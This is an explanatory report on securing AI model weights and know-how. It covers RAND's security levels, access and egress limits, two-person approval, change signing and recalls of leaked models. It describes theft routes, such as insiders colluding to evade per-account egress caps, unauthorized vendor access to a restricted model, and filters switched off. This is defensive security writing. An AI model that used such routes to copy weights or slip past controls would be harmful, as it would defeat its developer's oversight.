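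Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it found no evidence for this. OpenAI repeated the accusation in formal counterclaims on 27 November, also alleging that Apple had pressured suppliers and used unfair employment restrictions. *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*, by Larson, is one report of the counterclaims.

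Three days later, Apple asked to expand its own complaint from 104 alleged trade secrets to 481, many of them involving Tan. It claims that he moved tens of thousands of confidential files, along with his work email account, from a company laptop to his own computer (Engadget, *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*). Apple says it found the additional secrets through the early exchange of evidence. As of 2 December, the court hadn't ruled on the request, and no judge had found that any of the 481 items was a trade secret (Faisal, 2026, *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104*).

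### Proving that copied code shaped a model

Even if xAI had won access to OpenAI's evidence, it would still have needed to prove that OpenAI used the stolen code. The trade secret law firm Beck Reed Riden discusses this problem in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. An expert can compare two ordinary programs for signs of copying, such as a shared spelling mistake in a comment, but a trained model doesn't contain the code that trained it. Training usually starts from random values, so even two runs of the same code normally produce different weights. Fingerprints, which are features of a model that survive modification, can help show that one set of weights came from another, but they are little use against a competitor that trained its own model from scratch with copied code.

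Some secrets leave little evidence when departing staff take them to a competitor. A good setting for how quickly a model should learn may be a single number, which the competitor could have found by itself. Knowledge of what fails is even harder to trace. If one laboratory spent $10 million on a data mixture that made its model worse, a former employee can save her new employer the same expense by advising against the idea in a meeting. The new employer's records will contain no failed experiment and no explanation of why it was never run.

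The best evidence of copying is likely to be in the defendant's records of how the model was built. Engineers keep code in systems that store every change with its author and date. If a finished module of 3,000 lines arrived in one day from someone who had joined two weeks earlier, a jury might well infer copying. Six months of failed attempts would suggest that the team wrote it independently. Training logs show which settings the team tried and in what order, and internal messages may show who suggested them. Forensic images of an employee's computer can show whether they opened a file from their old job shortly before writing the new code. Since these records contain the defendant's secrets, judges often allow only outside lawyers and experts to see them.

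A company that proves a defendant used its secret must still show how much the secret mattered. Suppose stolen software keeps processors busier and cuts the cost of a $100 million training run by 4 percent, saving the defendant $4 million. The company may want a share of everything the model earns, but the defendant will answer that it would have trained the same model for $4 million more. A judge might also have to decide whether to restrict the model itself or only the software, which depends on how much of the model's performance came from the secret.

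### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights covers the part of this problem that file security can't solve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these insights as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They list 44 ways an adversary could obtain them, in nine categories, and describe five levels of security to match five levels of adversary. The framework builds on RAND's earlier report on weights.

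A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight is usually in several places at once. A training recipe, for example, may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who devised it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can steal the code, take the document or get one of those people talking. Many employees need to know the recipe to do their work. Copying a large model takes minutes even over a fast connection, but some insights are so small that an engineer can explain them, as with a tuning trick, in a few sentences at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

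The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the knowledge they need. If 200 researchers know a whole training recipe, any one of them can leave with all of it. If the company divides the recipe into four parts, with 50 people working on each and five managers who know the whole, most people who leave can take only a quarter of it. But researchers who can't see other teams' results may repeat their mistakes, and a good idea in one group may never reach the group that needs it.

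The first two levels of security are mostly measures that most companies handling sensitive techniques could adopt quickly. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme for spotting insider threats. At the fourth and fifth, a laboratory might need isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without a government's help. A developer that thought thieves were more likely to want its weights than its insights could reasonably choose level four for the weights and level two for the insights.

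These levels are expert judgments, and nobody has tested them against a record of actual leaks. Twenty specialists rated each route as feasible or not feasible. They considered human routes, such as careless conversation or recruitment by spies, highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. The court cases support their concern about insiders, although the alleged evidence in those cases mostly concerns files. An employee who took only an idea would be much less likely to end up in court.

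### The case for letting people move

Most of what engineers learn on the job is not secret, and they need it to earn a living. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses helped Silicon Valley overtake the older technology district around Boston, because workers could take their skills to other companies, including new ones. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer later found that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in other computer clusters. They found similarly high mobility elsewhere in California, which suggests that the law contributed to it. Their study measured how often people moved, but it is harder to show that these moves caused the region's success.

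AI research has spread in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of an insight that would have been valuable to steal before it was published. The method trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper on it in 2017. Two of the paper's six authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, and a third, Jan Leike, joined them in 2024. The method makes models more useful and helps developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, so other companies' users benefited when people who understood it moved.

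A developer also loses less control of an existing model when an engineer leaves with only her experience than when she takes a copy of the weights. The copy is a second working model that the developer can't shut down. Without it, her next employer must find the data and computing power to train its own model, and that company can be held responsible for the result. This is a good reason for developers to be strict about files and logins and more relaxed about what people remember.

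The argument is weaker for techniques that cheaply improve a model someone else has already trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams, or even individuals, could use such techniques to make publicly available models more capable. A former employee who knows such a technique doesn't need to take any weights, because she can apply it to an open-weight model.

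## How a developer guards its copies and controls changes

A developer can limit how many copies of its weights exist, who can access them and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, although it can't control what former staff remember. It also needs to control who can alter a running model, since a harmful change can affect every customer even if no one takes a copy.

### RAND's five security levels

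RAND's 2024 report on model weights sets out a scale for judging how well a developer protects them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and scored how feasible each method was for each class. Each of the scale's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, matches one class of attacker, as in the later study of algorithmic insights.

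| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules for copies | Rules for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, mostly in cloud data centres | The company trusts staff to keep files on its own systems |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Servers only, never laptops; regular searches for stray copies | Outside the level's aims, though the company logs access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central locations; no direct reading of the weights on networked machines | Background checks, approval by several people, caps on access |
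| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate machines with hardware limits on outgoing data | Stricter monitoring and occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use | Supervised access for everyone |

From SL3 upwards, the developer also needs independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

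The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best-funded states. The feasibility scores are rough averages of these opinions. Each score estimates how likely a single operation against an ordinary technology company is to succeed, so a developer attacked by many groups faces a higher total risk than any one score.

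Developers now use many of the measures in the RAND report, but they didn't necessarily get them from it. Anthropic had already discussed two-person control of weights in July 2023. RAND thanks Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief at the time, for his contribution, so the report partly collects ideas that developers already had. RAND offers its security levels as a "rough blueprint", not a formal standard.

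### Knowing and limiting the copies

A developer can't guard extra copies of a model that it doesn't know about, and a single less secure copy can defeat otherwise thorough security. RAND includes such copies in its list of 38 attack routes. At SL2, a developer must either prevent staff from making them or search its network for them regularly.

A developer can search for copies by hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a scan of the company's drives can find exact copies quickly. But the scan will miss a version that an engineer has compressed or saved in another format, because its hash is different. The inventory therefore has to list each altered version separately, with its location, its purpose and the people who can open it. It also has to include models that customers never see. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report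 described an internal model that the company had no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

At SL3, the developer keeps weights in a small number of central locations, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, and researchers can't freely make another copy. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them with limits on the output.

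Cutting the number of people with access to the weights and requiring two of them to act together work best in combination. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. If the theft requires two dishonest people, the chance that the group has at least two is 26 percent for 100 people and only 1.7 percent for 20. The 1 percent figure is invented for illustration, and in practice colleagues may influence one another.

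Some of the experts wanted to reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Letting most researchers use the weights without being able to copy them would resolve part of the disagreement.

### Using the weights without downloading them

Encryption protects a stored model from someone who takes the disk, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. At SL2, the developer keeps every key in a dedicated key management system. A hardware security module gives stronger protection. It is a separate device that uses a key on request but is designed never to release it.

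Encryption stops protecting the weights when the model runs, because ordinary processors can only compute with decrypted weights. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only in a protected area of the chip, which the machine's administrators can't read. For SL4, RAND wants the chip to generate the key in that area and keep it there. The experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, but in mid-2024 the technology for AI processors was still immature and didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

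RAND describes three ways to let staff use weights for everyday work while making the weights hard to copy. The most restrictive offers only functions that the security team has approved. For example, a customer-facing service can accept text and return text. Researchers who fine-tune a model need more. One function could take numbers representing the input and return the results of the model's final layer. A second would carry corrections backwards through the model, which is how training adjusts it. Even a small function needs careful review, because if it returned a single weight, someone could run it billions of times and reconstruct the model.

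Researchers who need more freedom could run any code on a secure server that limits how much data comes out. For the most flexible work, they could leave every electronic device at the door and enter a room with computers that have no outside connections. There they could read the weights directly, but could carry out only what they remember or write on paper.

All three options restrict research. Popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally require full access to the weights, so under any of these options, researchers could not use them on an ordinary networked computer. Some of that research aims to make models safer, and a developer that adopts any of the options too quickly could slow it down.

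### Limiting what leaves, and recording it

A limit on outgoing data makes a large model slow to steal over a network. In one of RAND's examples, a server accepts any amount of code and data but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model.

The report also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte. A thief who used the whole allowance would need about 83 years to remove one terabyte. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 first would cut this to 21 years. But the same example has 50 accounts, and 50 researchers working together could remove the smaller version in five months. Their combined allowance is 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times the report's suggested overall limit of 1 percent. A developer therefore has to cap the total as well as each person's share. RAND also advises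 assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of its files.

At SL4 the limit covers every connection, including the one to customers, and hardware enforces it. The report gives the example of 5 percent of the weights per year, which for a one-terabyte model allows about 1.6 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 400 tokens of ordinary text a second, enough for a chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second to serve eight people at once. Such a limit might suit a single server but not a whole data centre, and the report says the threshold needs more research. The experts disagreed strongly about this measure, with some calling it an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work and others thinking it ineffective and severely disruptive.

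Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. It hopes to make them low enough that a thief who has broken into its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone notices. To set the limits, the company also had to learn how data normally leaves its systems, which made unusual transfers easier to spot.

Requiring two people to approve access makes a stolen login less useful. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at that moment. The permission expires automatically. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve a complete new copy.

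Finally, the developer records who did what. From SL2, staff can add to the log but not edit it, so an insider can't easily erase the evidence. At SL3, people review samples of the logged activity while software looks for unusual patterns. Some companies also set up honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. If someone opens it, the security team gets an alert. RAND reports that many experts consider honeypots ineffective, but Anthropic uses them.

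### Who may change a running model

An engineer with the right permissions can load different weights into a service, rewrite its system prompt or turn off a filter. None of these changes requires taking a copy of the model, so limits on outgoing data won't stop them. RAND's report concentrates on theft and mostly leaves this problem aside. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a broader security goal of preventing sabotage and manipulation of its models as well as theft.

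At a careful developer, an engineer proposes each change in a system that records the author and the altered lines, and a second person reviews it. Once that person approves, an automated system packages the files, calculates their hash and signs it with a private key that no engineer can read. The machines that serve customers have a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. Before loading the model, each machine recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has altered even one weight since approval, the check fails and the model doesn't load.

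A valid signature shows that the files match the approved version, but not that the reviewer read the change or that the change was a good idea. It also covers only the signed files, so signing the weights doesn't protect a system prompt kept in a separate settings file that any engineer can edit.

Filters need the same control. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows that a safeguard outside the model can be off for a large number of conversations. An inventory of weight files alone would not have revealed this, because the filters are separate from the weights.

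At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to force a change through. It also recommends that the developer keep a read-only reference copy, or "gold image", of all software that protects the weights, and frequently compare the running software with it. A mismatch might come from a break-in or a mistake, and the developer needs to correct it in either case. RAND adds that the same method could protect other parts of the system.

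Anthropic has introduced extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code repositories. Engineers working in those repositories must sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it harder to submit code in a colleague's name, and specific teams own the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files, so that the extra checks don't slow engineers down much. But if Claude also wrote the code, it may overlook the same mistake in review that it missed while writing. A person still has to understand and take responsibility for changes to the model's own safeguards.

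Strict approval rules can also delay a repair. If a new version starts giving dangerous advice overnight, the company can't wait for a committee to meet. It can let the engineer on duty restore the last approved version without asking anyone first, and have colleagues review the decision the next day. This is much safer than letting the engineer install something new, because the older version has already passed review.

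### The Mythos access in April 2026

In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models, though no one has reported that they obtained its weights. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and limited it to selected partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* names Apple, Amazon and Cisco among those partners.

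Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites and still had access at the time of the report, according to Fortune (2026).

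Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that the group had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, but the public accounts don't establish this. On 28 April, California's Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) said, citing press reports, that three people were involved. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) adds that Anthropic said it had revoked their access and had no other concerns about access to the model.

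Most of the measures for guarding weights would have done little against this group. Its members apparently received ordinary answers over a connection meant for customers, so they did not need to decrypt a file or transfer a terabyte of data. To prevent such access, a developer has to check who at a vendor is using the model, give each person a separate login, cancel it when that person leaves the project, and look for unusual use of valid logins.

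Anthropic's 2025 security standard requires partners that run its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including role-based access, audit logs and protection against insiders. It isn't clear whether this requirement applied to the vendor in this case, but either way the developer depended on another company's staff to limit access to a restricted model.

Anthropic could still end the access because it controlled the service. In June 2026, it disabled two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers in response to a US government directive, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

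### How far practice has come

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard sets out the protections it requires for certain more dangerous models. In a May 2025 report on the standard, Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls, including software that lets only approved programs run on staff computers and separate checks on the tools and code it gets from suppliers. It had 5.2 percent of its employees working on security and related tasks. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of 5 percent of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger.

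Anthropic's standard looks weaker against insiders than SL3 on paper. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to systems that process the weights. It does not aim to stop "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and who could most easily take a copy. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data still hinder them, but Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop them. The standard also excludes state hackers who specifically target Anthropic.

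These exclusions would matter less if the company had tested its other controls thoroughly. Anthropic hires outside specialists to attack its systems, and outside auditors suggested important improvements to its first design. Auditors have also certified the company under several security and management standards. But a certificate means that a company met the standard's requirements at the time of the audit, which may not establish whether a determined thief could get the weights. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its own controls and ways around them.

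Other companies' older promises are less specific. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that OpenAI didn't distribute the weights of unreleased models outside the company except to its partner Microsoft. Meta had promised that only people who needed unreleased frontier weights for their jobs would have access to them. Both commitments reduce the number of people with access, but neither covers how many people that leaves or what stops one of them from making a copy.

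Developers have since begun to publish more about their risks. In February 2026 Anthropic issued its first risk report under a new version of its safety policy. Its August report described an incident that the company contained within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web. Nobody took weights or customer data. Even a response that fast could come too late to stop a theft, because a thief with a fast connection can copy a large model in less than 90 minutes and may start before the company notices.

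Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a company misses in its own report. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, saw unpublished material when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It concluded that the section didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* doesn't assess how well the company protects its weights, but a similar review of security would reveal more than another list of controls. Reviewers would have to keep some findings private, since publishing them would help attackers.

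### An owner for each model

A developer needs to know who is responsible for each model, including old ones that few people use. A 2023 White House executive order required companies to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models and how the companies protected them, VentureBeat reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even without it, a company has practical reasons to name one person who can approve copies, answer questions about the model and order its shutdown.

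The owner of a dangerous model needs the authority to refuse a colleague's request, and a deputy for when they are away. They don't need to be able to download the model, and security is better if they can't. Assigning ownership to a team, as Anthropic does for critical code, helps with reviewing changes. But teams change their names and members, so someone outside the team has to check that each entry in the inventory still leads to a person who accepts the job.

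Suppose that on 30 June a company disbands the six-person team that maintains an older model. Some customers still use the model, and two of the six were the only people who could approve changes to it. In July a customer finds that a filter no longer works. The remaining engineers know how to fix it but can't get approval. They can leave the fault in place or ask an administrator to override the approval rule, which may set a precedent.

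To prevent this, the company needs to appoint a new owner before the team leaves. The new owner should receive the inventory and the authority to approve changes. They also need to know who holds the keys, which outside vendors have access, and which copies the company must preserve for a court case or a contract. Written records may have gaps, so the new owner should practise the essential tasks while the old team is still available. They could restore the archived model on a clean machine, approve a small change and shut down a test service. The company should cancel the old team's logins only after that.

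### What tighter control costs

Clinton told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file that held Claude's weights. He also wanted researchers to feel that his team was helping them succeed. This is hard when each new experiment has to wait for a security review. A project that needed 30 two-day reviews in sequence would lose 60 days. Approving a type of experiment once, with fixed limits on data and access, would avoid most of that delay.

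Having fewer copies and keyholders also increases the risk of accidental loss. At SL5, RAND wants keys that nobody can recover through a back door or a spare key. This stops a thief from using the recovery system, but it rules out the backup keys that would protect the developer against losing access to its own archive.

One compromise is to split a secret into shares, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, any three of five people can reconstruct the secret, while two learn nothing about it. The company could then lose two shares without losing the model, and a thief would have to obtain three. The five people should work in different places and should not all report to the same manager. The company also has to replace the shares when someone leaves, or former staff may gradually collect enough of them to reconstruct the secret. This arrangement would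 probably not satisfy SL5, but it may be the safer choice for an archive that must last many years.

The case for guarding weights is stronger when a model has been withheld, as Mythos has, because even a year's delay before others have the same abilities gives software companies time to repair the flaws the model can find. Once a model's weights are public, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was "too late" to guard weights at all, because open models were already available and people knew how to train more.

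## What happens when a developer tries to recall a published or leaked model

A developer that publishes a model by mistake, or finds a leaked copy online, may try to recall it by deleting the original, asking websites to remove copies, and threatening or suing people who keep sharing them. These steps can make the model much harder to find, but they only work on people and companies the developer can identify and reach.

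### Where each step stops working

Deleting the original upload takes minutes. This stops downloads from that page and breaks programs that fetch the model from that address, but copies people have already downloaded keep working.

Next, the developer usually sends takedown notices to websites that host copies. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, shields a website from paying damages for its users' copyright infringements if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about. In the notice, the owner must identify the work and the location of the copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but doesn't have to attach evidence. No judge reviews the notice. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this a kind of censorship in Pluralistic (2026). A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, sworn under penalty of perjury.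 The website then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues the user first.

Copies on the same site cause a further problem. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, users can "fork" a repository (a project's folder and its history), creating a linked copy. Disabling one linked repository automatically disables all the others. Forks often differ from the original, so GitHub changed its policy in 2014. *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) explains that the copyright owner must now examine the forks and name each one to be disabled, and that GitHub separates the unnamed forks before it disables the rest. GitHub has since made an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. If the owner claims that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original, GitHub disables the whole network.

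Takedown notices are much less effective against BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. No central machine holds the file, and it stays available as long as one person with a complete copy keeps sharing it. The developer can ask websites to remove links to the torrent, but a link is a short piece of text that anyone can post again.

A host outside the United States may not have to follow the American takedown procedure. The developer would then need to start again under different rules, such as the European Union's rules for notices or local copyright law, which nearly every country has. If the model is on someone's own disk, there is no host to notify, but the developer could sue the person who has the copy if it could identify them.

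The table compares four attempts at a recall.

| Case | What came out | How fast it spread | What the owner or claimant did | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | Weights of an image generator | Public from the start | Stability AI requested removal, then withdrew the request; Runway later deleted its page | Exact copies on the same site |
| LLaMA (2023) | Weights of four language models | Torrent about a week after a limited release | Meta sent takedown notices | Copies from torrents and private downloads |
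| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Weights of language models | New uploads within hours | Microsoft deleted the model | Copies that users uploaded again |
| Claude Code (2026) | About 512,000 lines of source code | Thousands of copies within about a day | Anthropic pulled the release and sent a takedown notice, then narrowed it | Some direct copies and a rewrite |

### LLaMA: a leak from a limited release

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, which take up about 236 gigabytes in total at two bytes per weight. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a torrent link to the entire package appeared on the message board 4chan.

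Vice described the leak of Meta's model as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta didn't deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. More torrents followed, and CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page.

Users also uploaded the models to ordinary websites, where takedown notices could work. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download LLaMA. Meta's agent had looked at a sample of the forks and believed that all or most of them infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. This removed a convenient way to get the model but did not affect the torrents, which were elsewhere.

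In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak. They thought Meta should have expected it, given how little the company had done to protect the files. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. API access would have prevented researchers from leaking the weights, but also from examining them.

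In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, the successor to the leaked model, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leaked files then mattered less because people could lawfully get a better model from Meta.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a recall by someone who may not have been the owner

In October 2022, Runway, a New York company that makes video software, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling the release a leak of Stability's intellectual property. Hugging Face staff member julien-c replied publicly in *Legal issue(s)* that Hugging Face knew nothing about any agreement between the companies. He marked the page as disputed and asked both sides to explain themselves.

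Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, answered that there had been no breach. He wrote that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the University of Munich (LMU) had developed Stable Diffusion, and that version 1.5 continued their earlier published research. He thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability's lawyers soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion.

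The model stayed online, but nobody had decided who owned it. Runway and the university had contributed researchers, and Stability the computing power. Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles* describes the release of the original code as a joint effort by all three. Paying for a project doesn't by itself make the funder an author under copyright law, so Stability's claim would have depended largely on its contracts, which the companies didn't publish during the discussion.

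If Runway and the Munich researchers were joint authors, Runway's right to publish alone could also have depended on the country. In the United States, each joint author may publish the work and license it non-exclusively without the others' consent but must share the profits. German law generally requires the joint authors to agree. A written agreement before training began could have settled who was allowed to publish each version and who could withdraw it.

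Runway later deleted its own page, but this recall also failed. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the Hugging Face user ZXC172 keeps an archive of the model for people who need to test old software, and links to another copy with the same hash as Runway's original file. Because of the deletion, a user called aki0327 got an error message when trying to download the model and asked on the site's forum for access to be restored. Someone replied with the address of a replacement repository with the same content.

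Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-5B, a dataset that included links to suspected abuse images. Anyone who wants the model withdrawn for that reason now has to deal with many separate hosts and users, since no single party controls all the copies.

### WizardLM-2: withdrawn within hours

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later. The researchers had forgotten the toxicity testing that Microsoft requires before a release, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. By then several people had downloaded WizardLM-2, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that WizardLM-2 "effectively can never be removed from the internet".

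The model might have passed the missing test, so the omission doesn't show that it was dangerous. But if the model had failed, Microsoft would have found out after other people already had the files, when it was too late to act on the result.

The researchers had also released WizardLM-2 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so Microsoft would have had weak legal grounds for demanding that people take down their copies. The team said it would finish the test and release the model again, but apparently never did. Members of the team later joined Tencent, a Chinese technology company, so people who still run the model can't expect its creators to repair it at Microsoft.

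### Claude Code: a notice that hit the wrong people

The March 2026 leak exposed source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, not model weights. The code runs on the user's computer and manages the exchange with the model. Software companies usually compress such code into a form that is hard for people to read, but according to PiunikaWeb (2026), version 2.1.88 accidentally included a source map, a file of about 60 megabytes that lets anyone reconstruct the original. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that file in about half a second.

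Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* reports that the file revealed about 1,900 source files with 512,000 lines of code, and that a post on X purporting to link to the code drew more than 30 million views. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) considered the unreleased features in the code the most revealing part, since competitors could see how Anthropic planned to handle longer tasks and memory. Takedown notices can't make people who have read the code forget those plans.

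Anthropic deleted the release and sent GitHub a takedown notice, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. The French report *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion* says GitHub's records show a single notice applied to all of them, although some later reports describe 8,100 separate notices. The leaked code was in a repository linked to Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which holds material such as examples and documentation. When GitHub disabled the network of linked repositories, it also disabled forks of that public project. One developer lost a fork in which he had edited only a small file of instructions.

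Anthropic said the breadth of the takedown was unintentional and narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 forks, about 1.2 percent of those GitHub had disabled. GitHub restored the rest. Some users accused Anthropic of breaking the law, but the DMCA penalises a false claim of infringement only if the sender knew it was false, so an honest mistake carries little penalty even when it closes thousands of non-infringing projects.

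A year earlier, in March 2025, the same method had been more precise. Anthropic (2025) listed every fork it knew of in a notice to GitHub, and GitHub applied the notice to 15 repositories. If checking a repository takes five minutes, one person could check 15 in 75 minutes, but 8,100 would take 675 hours, and people would be making new copies the whole time.

The 2026 notice was unusually large even for GitHub. In 2025 the site processed 2,661 DMCA notices that affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). The Claude Code notice alone disabled about a sixth as many repositories as all the 2025 notices combined.

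Copies survived the notice. The French report found several still easy to reach on GitHub and others on Codeberg, a code-sharing site based in Germany. *Inside Claude Code* reports that users had forked the code more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic removed the release. That is about five times the number of repositories GitHub disabled.

### Whether copyright protects weights

A takedown notice relies on the sender having a copyright, which is doubtful for model weights. American copyright protects original works by human authors, but training software sets the weights through automatic adjustments, without anyone choosing their individual values.

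A developer probably has a weaker claim to copyright in a model's weights than a photographer has in a picture. Both rely on a machine, and both make choices that shape the result. A photographer gets copyright for choosing the scene and the moment, and can see roughly what the picture will look like. Engineers choose the training data, architecture and settings, but they can't predict what any weight will be. Copyright also doesn't protect methods or reward expense. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* that the effort of compiling a telephone directory didn't make the listings protectable. By the same reasoning, the expense of training a model wouldn't make its weights an original work.

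No American court appears to have ruled on whether copyright protects model weights. The closest case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which an appeals court refused copyright for a picture whose maker had named a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling leaves open how much human choice is enough for copyright when people direct the machine. The European Union has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment, but weights fit it poorly because it covers collections of independent items, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

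A website can remove a model file without first deciding whether the model is copyrighted. Removing the file keeps the website's protection from liability under the DMCA, so Meta could get 403 repositories disabled without proving that LLaMA had a copyright. A user could contest the copyright claim by sending a counter-notice, but would then risk a lawsuit from a very large company over a file that is available elsewhere.

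Meta's position attracted criticism because the company was using copyright to protect its model while defending itself against authors who said it had trained its models on their books, according to a report summarised in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. The positions aren't strictly contradictory, since Meta can argue both that training on a book is lawful and that it owns the resulting weights. But a court that finds little human authorship in the weights would weaken the second argument.

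The owners of the training material might also have a claim. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the images used to train it, because the weights didn't store them. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a songwriter might be able to demand the removal of a model that its developer wants to keep online.

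If copyright doesn't protect a model, its developer would still have contracts and trade secret law. But a contract binds only people who accepted it, not someone who downloads the model from a torrent. A trade secret claim could succeed against the person who leaked the files, but the files may lose trade secret protection once they are public.

### Whether a developer can revoke an open licence

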